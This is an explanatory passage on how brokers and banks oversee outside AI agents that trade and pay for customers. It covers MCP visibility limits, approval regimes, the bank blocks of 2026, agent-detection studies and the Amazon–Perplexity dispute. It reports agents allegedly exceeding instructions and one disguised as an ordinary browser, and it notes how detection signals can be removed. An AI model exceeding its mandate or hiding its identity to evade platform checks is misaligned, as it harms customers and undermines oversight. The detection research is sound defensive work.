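# What a platform can and cannot oversee when outside AI agents act through it

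## How does an AI agent come to place an order on someone else's platform?

An AI agent is a computer program built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can take actions as well as write text. In 2026 some brokers began letting customers connect these agents to their accounts, and an agent can now buy and sell shares with a customer's money while the customer is asleep. The agent usually runs outside the broker's systems, on the customer's own laptop or an AI company's servers. The broker receives the agent's orders but does not normally receive the customer's instruction, the material the agent read, or anything the model wrote before it acted. The broker therefore has to decide what to allow, and may later have to explain what happened, when others hold much of the relevant information.

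Banks, card issuers and shops can be in the same position. Here, "platform" means any service on which an agent acts for a customer, and "order" means any request that commits the customer to a trade, a payment or a purchase.

### One order from start to end

*Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American broker Robinhood, includes a sample request to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one share (ticker symbol ROAR) and 80% in another (HMNI). Suppose a customer puts $1,000 into an account for the agent, opens Claude Desktop and types a slightly longer version, "Keep 20% of this money in ROAR and 80% in HMNI, and look at the news before you trade."

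Claude Desktop is the agent application, the program in which the agent runs. It relies on a language model to work out what to do. It combines the customer's sentence, the conversation so far and a description of the available functions into one text, which it sends to the model provider, the company that runs the model (here Anthropic). The model only takes in text and produces text, but it becomes part of an agent because the application treats output in a fixed form as a request to carry something out. Such a request is called a tool call, and it contains the name of a function and the details the function needs, such as a share symbol and an amount.

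An early version of the list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* has ten functions, and the model might call several of them to act on the customer's sentence. The model first calls get_portfolio, and Robinhood returns the account's value and the cash available. The application adds this answer to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which then calls get_equity_quotes for the two share prices. The agent gets the news elsewhere, perhaps through a web search that the application provides, and Robinhood has no part in that step. Next, the model calls review_equity_order, which simulates an order and returns any warnings. If the customer has asked to see trades beforehand, the agent can then show them the preview. Finally, the model calls place_equity_order twice, once for $200 of ROAR and once for $800 of HMNI.

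Robinhood receives each call as a structured request. The broker must check that the request comes with a valid permission, that the agent may trade in this account, that the account holds enough money and that the share is open for trading. It then handles the order much like any other, sending it to an exchange or to a trading firm that takes the other side of the trade. The shares appear in the account and the customer gets a phone notification.

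Some weeks later ROAR has risen by half and HMNI has not moved. The holdings are now worth $300 and $800, so ROAR makes up about 27% of the total. To get back to 20% of $1,100, the agent sells $80 of ROAR and buys $80 of HMNI. Neither order includes the target split of 20% and 80%, and a customer who had come to like ROAR less might have placed the same two orders.

This path involves five parties: the customer, the agent application, the model provider, the platform and the market. One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it provides both the application and the model to a customer using Claude Desktop. A customer can also write the application. Another broker, eToro, invites people in its launch announcement (*For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade*) to connect "a Python script" or a custom trading bot. There can also be a sixth party, a firm that sells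 connections to brokers. Connect Trade (2026), one such firm, announced in March a single link through which financial apps can connect their users' accounts at more than 20 brokers to an AI model.

Few instructions are more definite than the 20/80 one. One of eToro's early testers gave an agent a similarly clear rule, which was to move into defensive holdings when the VIX, an index of expected stock market swings, goes above 25 and return to shares when it drops below 20. Other instructions leave far more to the model. Robinhood's own samples include a request to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a 19-year-old investor whose agent sifts data on large options trades, scores the trades on several factors and buys when it rates one as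 high-confidence.

### How the agent gets in

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. Without a shared standard, someone has to write code to connect each application to each broker's API (the interface through which programs use a service). With MCP, the platform runs a server that publishes a list of functions, each with a written description. Any application that supports the standard can fetch the list, give it to whatever model it uses and send the model's tool calls back to the server. A broker builds the server once and can then accept whichever model the customer prefers. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, gives this as part of the reason so many launches fell within half a year. The platform also decides which functions to list, and in the launches Chmiel describes, no agent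 could deposit or withdraw money.

The agent can see from the list of functions what it can ask for, but the platform still needs to know whose account the request concerns and whether the customer agreed. With Robinhood, the customer copies the web address of the broker's MCP server into the agent application and logs in with Robinhood to approve the connection, opening a dedicated account for the agent in the process. Ynet's *מהפכה במסחר העצמאי*, a rather promotional Israeli article, describes similar steps at Interactive Brokers, another large American broker. The customer finds the broker in the AI service's list of connectors, logs in through the broker without giving the AI service the password, and then reviews and approves the permissions.

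After such a login, the application typically gets an access token. This is a long string of characters that the platform issues to give the application permission to do only certain things in the customer's account. The application attaches the token to every call, and the platform can cancel it without changing the customer's password. Connect Trade uses OAuth, the usual standard for issuing tokens in this way. eToro instead has the customer copy a key from its website and give it to the agent, but the key has the same function and works only for one sub-portfolio.

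An agent may be able to read more accounts than it can trade in. At Robinhood, an outside agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, but can trade only in the dedicated one. In June, Adoni (2026) wrote in *Will the AI Agent Kill the Trading App?* that the agent could not automatically view the customer's main portfolio. Robinhood's documentation contradicts this, and is the better authority on its own product.

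### Passwords, and agents that the platform runs

An agent can also get in without a token. The customer gives it a username and password, and it uses the website or app as a person would. The application opens a browser, sends the contents of the page to the model, and turns the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. The platform receives only a login with the right password, and has neither published a list of functions for the agent nor granted a program separate permission. When Robinhood (2026) opened its MCP server in May, it offered direct access as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs". Unofficial APIs are interfaces that outsiders build without the company's support. Whether a platform can recognise an agent behind a customer's login is a separate problem, which matters in practice because some banks began to block agents in October 2026.

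The platform can also run the agent itself. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app without connecting an outside application. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes a demonstration he watched, in which the user named the agent, chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and gave it instructions in plain English. He reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. In its own post, Robinhood said only that the product was "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

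With an agent of this kind, the customer's words pass through the broker. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which governed a test among employees before the release, Robinhood supplied the interface, the tools and the agent's memory, and logged the prompts, output and actions. Anthropic ran the model on its own systems, where it received the prompts along with account data such as positions and order history. The terms for the public may differ on some of these points, but because the broker operates the application, it has the customer's instruction in its own records even if the model runs elsewhere. The broker does not create such a record itself when the agent comes from outside.

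A single broker can offer more than one of these routes. Robinhood has its own agents and has also kept its MCP server open. Public, a smaller American broker, "built its own agent from scratch", according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, and Roberts also counts it among the firms that let customers connect outside agents.

### The launches of 2026

In mid-2025, ordinary investors had almost no products that connected AI agents to live accounts. At least ten retail brokers and software vendors added such connections between January and June 2026, according to Chmiel's report on a study by the trade publication Finance Magnates. Nine of the ten named Claude as a model customers could use, and five named ChatGPT.

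eToro's Agent Portfolios belong to this first wave. A customer sets aside at least $200 in a sub-portfolio and the agent trades there by itself. Moomoo followed in April, and in May so did cTrader, a trading program made by the software company Spotware. Robinhood opened on 27 May, for shares only, and on the same day introduced a virtual credit card with which an agent can shop. OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT financial features of its own, but those could only analyse a customer's accounts, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* noted at the time; the ability to trade came from the broker's side. Interactive Brokers connected Claude on 1 June and put every order the agent drafted into a tab where the customer had to approve it. By late June ThinkMarkets was also letting agents place orders.

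Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 25 August. The bank told Reuters it was the first in Europe to do so for the major assistants, according to *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026). Its customers must approve each trade. In October, Interactive Brokers added an option called Autonomous Trading. Eligible customers who choose it move money into a separate partition of their account, where the agent can submit orders without approval of each one. Customers can still use the older option, which requires their approval.

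The brokers therefore differ considerably in what they let an agent do alone, and their policies change quickly. PYMNTS still listed Interactive Brokers as "advisory-only" when it covered the Scalable launch in August. The June entries in this table may also be out of date.

| Platform | What the agent may do | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG (Australia) | Read only | June 2026 | Adoni |
| Scalable Capital | Prepare orders; the customer approves each one | August 2026 | Hong |
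| Capital.com (Middle East and North Africa) | Trade in the main account after a two-step confirmation | June 2026 | Adoni |
| Interactive Brokers, AI Integration | Draft orders; the customer reviews and submits them | October 2026 | Interactive Brokers |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Place orders unattended in a separate partition | October 2026 | Interactive Brokers |
| cTrader | Place orders after confirmation; the customer can switch confirmation off | June 2026 | Adoni |
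| ThinkMarkets | Place orders; approval terms not reported | June 2026 | Adoni |
| eToro Agent Portfolios | Place orders unattended in a sub-portfolio | First half of 2026 | eToro |
| Robinhood, outside agent | Place orders unattended in a dedicated account, if the customer has told it not to ask | November 2026 | Finder |
| Robinhood Agents (run by Robinhood) | Place orders after approval; the customer can switch approval off | September 2026 | Robinhood |

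In this table, "approval" means two different things. At Interactive Brokers, no order exists until the customer approves the draft on the broker's own screen. At Robinhood, an outside agent may show the customer a preview in the chat, but whether it waits for an answer has depended on the customer's instructions. Robinhood has begun adding its own approvals for outside agents, though not all customers had them by November, according to the comparison site Finder. Finder also reports that outside agents at Robinhood can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares.

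Robinhood reported over 50,000 agent accounts in the first few weeks and more than 70,000 by early July. The Information compared the July figure with Robinhood's total of 27.7 million customers, which makes roughly one agent account for every 400 customers. By the end of September, over 150,000 customers had opened one. Finder's latest figure, attributed to Robinhood, is about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion in trades, or about $8,000 per customer since the launch. These are Robinhood's own numbers, and agents do not necessarily trade in every account opened. Less information is available for other brokers. The American head of Moomoo, who has a commercial interest in the product, forecast in Hindustan Times that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year.

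Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as agents "transacting" on the platform, but a tool use can also be a request for a share price or an account balance. Spread over 150,000 customers, the figure comes to about 200 uses per customer per day, and probably only a small fraction of them are orders.

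## What does the platform see, and what stays hidden from it?

Robinhood's record of the 20/80 trade shows that the agent asked for the portfolio and two share prices, previewed the trades and placed two orders. Each entry has a time, the name of a function and its parameters, such as "ROAR, buy, $200". There may be a minute without any calls while the agent was reading the news, but Robinhood couldn't tell whether it was doing that or waiting for the customer to answer a question. The record doesn't include what the customer told the agent. Someone at Robinhood could work out the 20/80 split from the two amounts, but not whether the customer had asked for that split or the agent had chosen it.

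### What reaches the platform

The access token links every call to one customer and to the permission that customer gave. Under its privacy policy, the broker Robinhood also collects technical details such as the date and time of access, the features someone uses, and device identifiers, including the IP address. According to ConductAtlas' *Robinhood Privacy Policy* (2026), an outside record of changes to that policy, the policy explicitly covered activity "through an external artificial intelligence (AI) agent" from 18 August. The IP address is less informative when a customer uses such an agent, because it may belong to an AI company's server rather than the customer's phone.

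The platform may also learn the application's name. According to the changelog for MCP's major revision of 28 July 2026, applications "SHOULD identify themselves on each request" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In technical standards, the capitalised word marks a recommendation, so an application can leave its name out, and any name it gives is whatever its developer typed in. The only things it must send with each request are the protocol version and a list of the features it supports, neither of which identifies the model.

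Robinhood supplies the balances and prices, so it can keep a copy of everything the agent read from it before an order. It could find that an agent bought at a price it had fetched an hour earlier, or that it never checked how much cash was available. Robinhood's function list includes a call that fetches quotes for up to 20 stocks. If an agent asks for 20 quotes and buys two of the stocks, it may have considered and rejected the other 18, or it may only have wanted them for comparison. A preview that never becomes an order is also ambiguous. The agent may have dropped the idea, the customer may have said no in the chat, or the laptop may have gone to sleep.

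Some of these records probably contain very few orders. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president at the broker, told The Information that some customers appeared to use their agent accounts mainly for research, and that others were setting several agents against each other to compare results.

Robinhood's interface is fairly typical in what it exposes. B2Broker's *Overview* describes the MCP connection for B2Trader, trading software that brokers offer to their customers. The read-only version has 23 functions, which cover prices, order books, balances, open positions, past orders and analytics. The full version adds 16 more, which let the agent place, cancel and close orders, set price triggers, and act on many orders or positions at once, so a single call can contain several decisions.

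The platform has a harder time working out which calls belong together. Earlier revisions of MCP had session IDs that a platform could use to group related calls. The July revision removed them, and MCP's draft text forbids a server to treat an open connection as a conversation. If a customer has two chats open, one about rebalancing and one about a speculative purchase, the calls from both can arrive mixed together, and the platform cannot reliably sort them by chat. It can connect some of them by issuing its own reference, such as a preview number that the agent must quote when it places the order. The standard also describes optional tracing identifiers that an application can attach to its requests.

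Retries cause a related problem. If the connection breaks before an answer arrives, the July revision requires the application to send the request again as a new one, with a new ID. Suppose the connection breaks just after Robinhood accepts the $80 sale of ROAR. A second request to sell $80 arrives a few seconds later, and its ID does not mark it as a repeat. Unless Robinhood has built in another check, such as an order reference that stays the same across retries, it cannot tell whether the connection failed or the agent decided to sell twice.

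### Who holds the rest

The table covers the case where an outside agent connects through MCP and three separate companies run the application, the model and the platform. "Yes" means that a party receives the item, whether or not it keeps it. The table leaves out the market because the market receives only the order that the broker passes on.

| Item | Customer | Agent application | Model provider | Platform |
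|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and access token | Account | Yes | Account details the agent reads | Yes |
| Name of the application | Yes | Yes | Usually | As the application declares it |
| Tool calls to the platform, with parameters | If the application shows them | Yes | Yes | Yes, with arrival times |
| Account data and prices the agent read | If the application shows them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
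| Errors, retries and cancellations | If the application shows them | Yes | Those that the application passes on | Those that reach it |
| Result of the order | Yes | If the agent checks | If the agent checks | Yes |
| The customer's other activity at the broker | Yes | What the agent reads | What the agent reads | Yes |
| Other customers' orders at the broker | No | Only from its own users | Only from users of its models | Yes |
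| The customer's instruction and later corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the customer meant by them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Web pages and results from other tools | Sometimes | Yes | Parts that the application passes on | No |
| Stored memory from earlier chats | Sometimes | Yes | Parts that the application passes on | No |
| Model and its settings | Usually the model's name | Yes | Yes | No |
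| Reasoning trace | Often a summary | Often a summary | Yes | No |
| Alternatives the agent rejected | If the agent mentions them | If the model's output includes them | If the model wrote them down | Hints, such as an unused preview |
| Approval given in the application | Yes | Yes | If it is part of the chat | No |

No party in the table has all the information. The platform has the most about what happened in the account and in the market. It is also the only party that can compare one customer's agent with those of all its other customers, whichever AI company they use. The model provider has the most about how the agent reached its decision, but may never learn whether the order went through. A customer who writes the application and runs an open model at home has everything in the middle two columns.

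One row of the table, what the customer meant, is known only to the customer. In the 20/80 example, "look at the news before you trade" can mean that bad news should delay a trade, that it should change the split, or only that the customer wants to hear about it. An agent that moves to 10/90 after a profit warning at ROAR has either followed this instruction or broken it, depending on which the customer meant. The full conversation would help a reviewer at the broker a good deal, but it might not settle which meaning was intended.

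The last row matters most in an ordinary complaint. In MCP the application handles the customer's consent, and the platform gets no record of it from the protocol. If the agent shows a preview in the chat and asks whether to go ahead, it makes the same place_equity_order call when the customer types "yes" as when the customer types "no" and the agent misreads it. B2Trader has both arrangements. The assistant inside its trading screen confirms each trade with the customer, so the software takes part in the confirmation. With an outside agent on the full version, the customer agrees once, on a consent screen during setup, and B2Broker describes the arrangement after that as "full trading, with no per-action confirmation".

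eToro is a partial exception to the row on instructions. The sample request in eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation* creates a sub-portfolio with a name, "momentum-strategy-v1", and a description, "Momentum-based equity strategy". (Momentum investors buy shares that have recently been rising.) eToro therefore receives a few words about the purpose of the trading, which Robinhood's order functions, going by their names and descriptions, do not ask for. But the person or program that sets up the portfolio writes the description, and the one in the sample has no limits in it, such as a maximum loss or a list of permitted shares. It would also go out of date if the customer later told the agent to do something else and nobody changed the label.

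### Why the platform receives so little

Much of this is deliberate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, includes the principle that servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation". The full history stays with the application, which passes each server only the context it needs. This separation protects a customer who connects several services to the same chat, such as a broker, an email account and a medical records service. Without it, the broker could read the emails, and a badly run or malicious server could collect everything from the others.

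The principle does not technically prevent a platform from learning more. A platform writes the descriptions of its own functions, so it could add a text field for the model to fill in with the purpose of an order. If the application supports it, the platform can also answer a call with a question for the customer and wait for the reply before it acts. The July release has an official extension, which Model Context Protocol (2026) described on its blog, that lets a platform supply its own interactive screen for the application to show inside the chat. A broker could use one to show the customer an order. But all of these methods go through the application, so the broker would still depend on software it does not run. Whether it could rely on the reasons it received this way is a separate question.

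Another route, an MCP feature called sampling, is being phased out. It lets a server send text through the application to the customer's model and get the result back. The server can also request that the application add context from other connected servers to that text. The July revision deprecates both, meaning they still work but new software should not adopt them.

The AI companies have their own rules for services that want to be listed in their directories. In 2025, Anthropic told developers to collect only the data they needed from a user's context, and no extra conversation data, even for logging. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines for ChatGPT apps barred them from retrieving or reconstructing the full chat. A broker that required the conversation so far with every order would have broken both sets of rules.

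It is less clear whether such rules cover the connections through which agents trade. B2Broker says the read-only version is listed in the Claude and ChatGPT directories, while customers connect the full version by pasting in its address. Robinhood likewise tells customers to add its server to Claude Desktop as a custom connector and to ChatGPT through Developer Mode. A service that never applies for a listing skips the directory's review, though the AI company's general terms may still restrict it.

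The platform also lacks access to the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes for itself before it acts, but for a different reason. The model's developer may withhold the trace even from the customer using the model. OpenAI has kept the raw traces of its reasoning models from users since it released the first one, o1, in September 2024. It cited competitive advantage among its reasons and provides summaries instead. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic could also give an application the trace in encrypted form. The application cannot read the encrypted text, but returns it with its next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. So even a customer who wanted to send the broker everything might have only a summary to send. Even a full trace might not reflect what determined the action.

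Customers have reasons to prefer that the broker not see what they tell an agent. Someone deciding how much to invest may mention debts, a divorce or an illness. They may also mention the highest price they would pay for a share, which would help a trading firm on the other side of the order if the broker passed it on. At present most of the information flows from the broker to the agent. An outside agent at Robinhood can read all of the customer's accounts, while the broker receives a function name and a few parameters. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that once a customer shares account data with an AI company, the data leaves the broker's security environment and falls under the AI company's terms. The AI company can thus end up with much of the broker's data on the customer.

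### Can Robinhood review what a customer asked an outside agent to do?

In August a Robinhood spokesperson told Finance Magnates that if a trade or payment looks off, support staff can "review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and see what the agent did (Adoni, 2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*). The wording comes from the 27 May announcement in which Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents. The press has since repeated the claim, sometimes in a stronger form. Quartz (2026) wrote that staff could pull up "the full history of what instructions a user gave an agent". Finder lists the review among the product's safety features in a guide that covers both outside agents and Robinhood's own, without distinguishing between the two.

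Robinhood must have been referring to outside agents when it first made the statement, because customers had no others. The company did not announce Robinhood Agents until 29 September. Yet the ten functions on its early list are for reading account data, looking up shares, and previewing, placing and cancelling orders. None is meant to pass on the customer's request, and under MCP the conversation stays with the application.

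The statement could still be true in a narrower sense if "what you asked the agent to do" refers to the tool calls, because staff can compare the order the agent sent with the trade Robinhood carried out. That would help with a pricing error or a duplicate, but not if a customer asked for $80 of ROAR and the agent ordered $800, because Robinhood's records would contain an order for $800 and a matching trade.

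The functions might also have a text field for the customer's request. Robinhood's public list doesn't rule this out, because it gives only names and short descriptions. If the field exists, staff would read the model's version of the request, which could contain the same misunderstanding that led to the bad trade. Any customer with a connected agent could check for the field, because an application that connects to an MCP server fetches the full definition of each function, including its parameters.

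The statement also covers payments. In an example from the same announcement, a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of sneakers when the price drops below $300, and the agent pays with Robinhood's virtual card. Suppose the agent pays $340. Robinhood has a record of the charge, the shop and the amount. Its systems also store any spending limit the customer set on the card and whether the customer chose to approve each purchase. But if the customer mentioned the $300 only in the chat, nothing in Robinhood's card records makes the charge look wrong.

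In the May announcement, Robinhood also says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. This disclaimer does not strictly contradict the promise, since a company can look into a complaint without having watched the agent beforehand, but it makes it less likely that Robinhood was collecting customers' instructions all along.

The claim is much easier to believe for an agent that Robinhood runs itself. Under its employee-test agreement, Robinhood kept the agent's memory, prompts, output and actions. The customer terms for an assistant in its app have a similar clause covering queries, commands and responses. With records like these, support staff could compare the customer's words with the order, though neither document lists the model's reasoning trace among the records. On the published evidence, the claim can hold as worded for Robinhood's own agents.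 It was first made about outside agents, and for those it holds only if the customer supplies the conversation or Robinhood receives something that its public documents do not describe.

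## Can the platform tell that an agent is acting, and which one?

When an agent connects through MCP, the platform knows that a program is acting because the customer approved a connection for one. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password is much harder to recognise. Suppose a customer gives an agent the login details for a bank account and asks it to pay the electricity bill. The agent enters the username and password on the bank's website. If the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer passes it on. Every check succeeds because the customer has given the agent the correct details.

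An agent that uses the customer's login is "indistinguishable from the customer" to the bank's systems, according to a legal update in the National Law Review. It has all the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code, still shows that the customer took part in the login, but it can't show who uses the account afterwards. The update therefore goes a little too far in saying that this kind of login defeats multi-factor authentication.

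Agents that run on an AI company's servers are easier to spot than agents that run in a browser on the customer's own computer. In the second case, the bank receives requests from an ordinary browser at a home internet address. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent, which runs on servers, always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. It pasted text with Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

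### The restrictions of October 2026

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can fill in forms, book flights and make payments on other companies' websites. Within weeks several large American banks announced they would keep such agents out of customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, named Muse and another agent, Instinct, on an earnings call on 13 October and warned of "rogue agents".

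IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays Axios reporting that in many cases customers had handed over their login details themselves. Some agents had also contacted the banks' call centres, where a bank has no browser activity to examine. Axios reported that some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, but it identified no confirmed financial losses. Morgan Stanley, which has also begun blocking outside agents, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

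Charles Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so a low count of blocked agents could mean that few try to get in or that most get in unnoticed. The broker's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a weekly report on the agents it turns away. Digital Trends puts the number at ten to twenty a week for the major agents, which is small for a firm that holds $13.33 trillion of clients' assets. Wurster takes it as a sign that people are not yet ready to trust AI with their accounts.

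Schwab is meanwhile testing an approved route for AI access. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders can connect one AI model through MCP. Schwab controls the login and does not let the model move money.

Some Canadian banks soon adopted similar restrictions. RBC, BMO and TD told reporters that they block outside agents, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). CIBC said it does not support agents opening or accessing accounts, Scotiabank said it would limit agents, and National Bank was still watching developments.

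| Institution | Policy on outside agents | Access that remains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with a customer's details or act in the account | Read-only data through services such as Plaid | National Law Review |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers | National Law Review |
| Bank of America | May not move money | Read-only data through approved connections | PYMNTS |
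| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | MCP pilot with one model, which may not move money | EconoTimes |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking them | Not reported | IBTimes UK |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November | Not restricted, but the bank may end it at any time | National Law Review |
| RBC, BMO, TD | Block them | Not reported | The Canadian Press |

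Hill (2026) reported in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* on 2 November that financial services lawyers expected the use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. In August the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposed rule on access to bank data for White House review. One open issue is who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could affect whether a bank has to deal with an agent.

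### Security or cheap deposits?

Banks give security and liability as their reasons. Wurster worries that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent, so "something could go wrong and who's liable?" Transfers are the most worrying because they are hard to reverse. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning firm Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer."

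Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from transfers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, a household would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Banks lend these deposits out at higher rates, and one estimate in the National Law Review puts the potential cost of losing them at $47 billion a year. Lohrfink similarly argues that most people would move their savings if they only had to tell an agent to do it, and that banks benefit from the bother of moving them.

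The Czech article *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům*, from Centrum.cz, points out that companies shutting out outside agents are building their own. JPMorgan is working on Smart Cash, which will move customers' spare cash for them, and Schwab has an assistant named Charley.

The ban on moving money fits both explanations. The brokers that welcomed agents earlier in the year didn't let them withdraw money either, which suggests that the security concern is real, although brokers can also profit from idle cash. The Schwab pilot shows that recognising the agent isn't the only problem, because Schwab knows which model is connected and still doesn't let it move money. Once a bank can reliably identify an agent and cap how much it can send, security will be a poor explanation for refusing small transfers to a better-paying account elsewhere.

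### What sets an agent's browsing apart

A bank that wants to block agents that log in with valid passwords usually has to detect them by how they use the website. Wang and colleagues built a site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. A script on each page recorded typing, scrolling and pointer movements.

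Cursor movement was one of the clearest signals. A person's cursor leaves a trail across the page, while the agents' cursors jumped straight to the target when they clicked. Typing also differed. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages. Manus pressed keys an average of only 1.4 milliseconds apart, and Claude, unless told otherwise, filled in fields without any keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

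Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these signals, a program that assigns each visit to one of the seven agents or to a human. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses an agent's visits or wrongly attributes other visits to that agent. Using behaviour alone, the classifier scored above 0.999. Using technical details of the browser instead, such as screen size and fonts, it scored only 0.82, because several agents had identical details. For comparison, the researchers turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Those controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself.

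A site can also use the timing and form of the requests that reach its server. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on six agents, combining these signals with the agents' behaviour on the page. Some of their test pages would reveal an agent that reads the page's code instead of looking at the screen. On one, for example, a button appeared only when the cursor hovered over a panel. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network traffic but used the mouse and keyboard differently. The classifier made no mistakes when it used all the signals, but its F1 score was just over 0.6 after only three requests. This matters to a bank, which would want to identify an agent before it reaches the payment page.

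*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, 2026) explains why agents are so easy to detect at present. Many control the browser through an automation tool such as Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The signal is therefore "not evidence of agent reasoning". Choudhary could still detect every agent after removing the most obvious feature, the jumping cursor. But the other features all depend on the same kind of tool, so a developer who replaced it could remove several at once.

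### Would this work at a bank?

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the classifier had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task left out of its training data, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the technical details of the browser kept it above 0.93. However, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise computers, because the locally run agents used the same few test machines for all the tasks and the students used their own.

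Real customers are also more varied than 56 students. Someone who uses a password manager fills in a login form without typing, and someone who navigates by keyboard or with a screen reader may hardly move the pointer. Even rare mistakes matter at a bank's scale. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a bank's ten million daily logins. A detector that catches every agent but wrongly flags one customer login in a thousand would also flag about 10,000 customer logins a day, so half of its alarms would be false.

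Telling which language model is behind an agent is even harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this using only visits they already knew came from agents. They had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same agent program, then tried to identify each model from its actions and the length of its pauses. The best result, an F1 score of 0.96, was for one model on one set of tasks. The average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

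The classifier did much worse when conditions differed from those in its training data. In a test with six models, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on one agent program and tested it on another, and its score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on Amazon and testing on Wikipedia, or the reverse, gave scores below 0.30. Random pauses between actions also lowered the score sharply. In each case, new training data helped a great deal. With examples from both agent programs, the score returned to between 0.74 and 0.81, and retraining with random pauses recovered most of the loss. Fitting the classifier takes about three seconds, so most of the work is collecting examples.

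A platform would have to keep collecting training examples, because new models appear every few weeks and the classifier is not good at noticing an unfamiliar one. Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, was among the hardest to recognise as new when it was left out. On three of the four sets of tasks, the classifier did worse than chance at this. Identification also takes time, so an agent paying a single bill might finish before the classifier can identify it reliably. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and keypresses, and 0.72 after a hundred.

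All four studies deal with agents that use web pages. An agent that sends tool calls through MCP has no cursor or keyboard, so the platform loses the signals that worked best and has only the timing, order and content of the calls. The platform identifies the program mostly by what the program declares.

### Declared names and the Amazon case

In the simplest declaration, a program names itself, as applications can in MCP. On the web, every browser sends a short description of itself with each request, but a program can copy another browser's description.

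The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, then restarted it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from the site. That same month, Amazon introduced rules that require agents to identify themselves and forbid them to pose as ordinary users.

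In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It found that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal computer-hacking law. It was the first such court to rule on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. For the purposes of that law, the court treated the agent's visit as the customer's, as a bank's login system would.

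Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court. The ruling, as reported, does not require Amazon to open its site to agents, and on 21 September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse.

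### Signed requests

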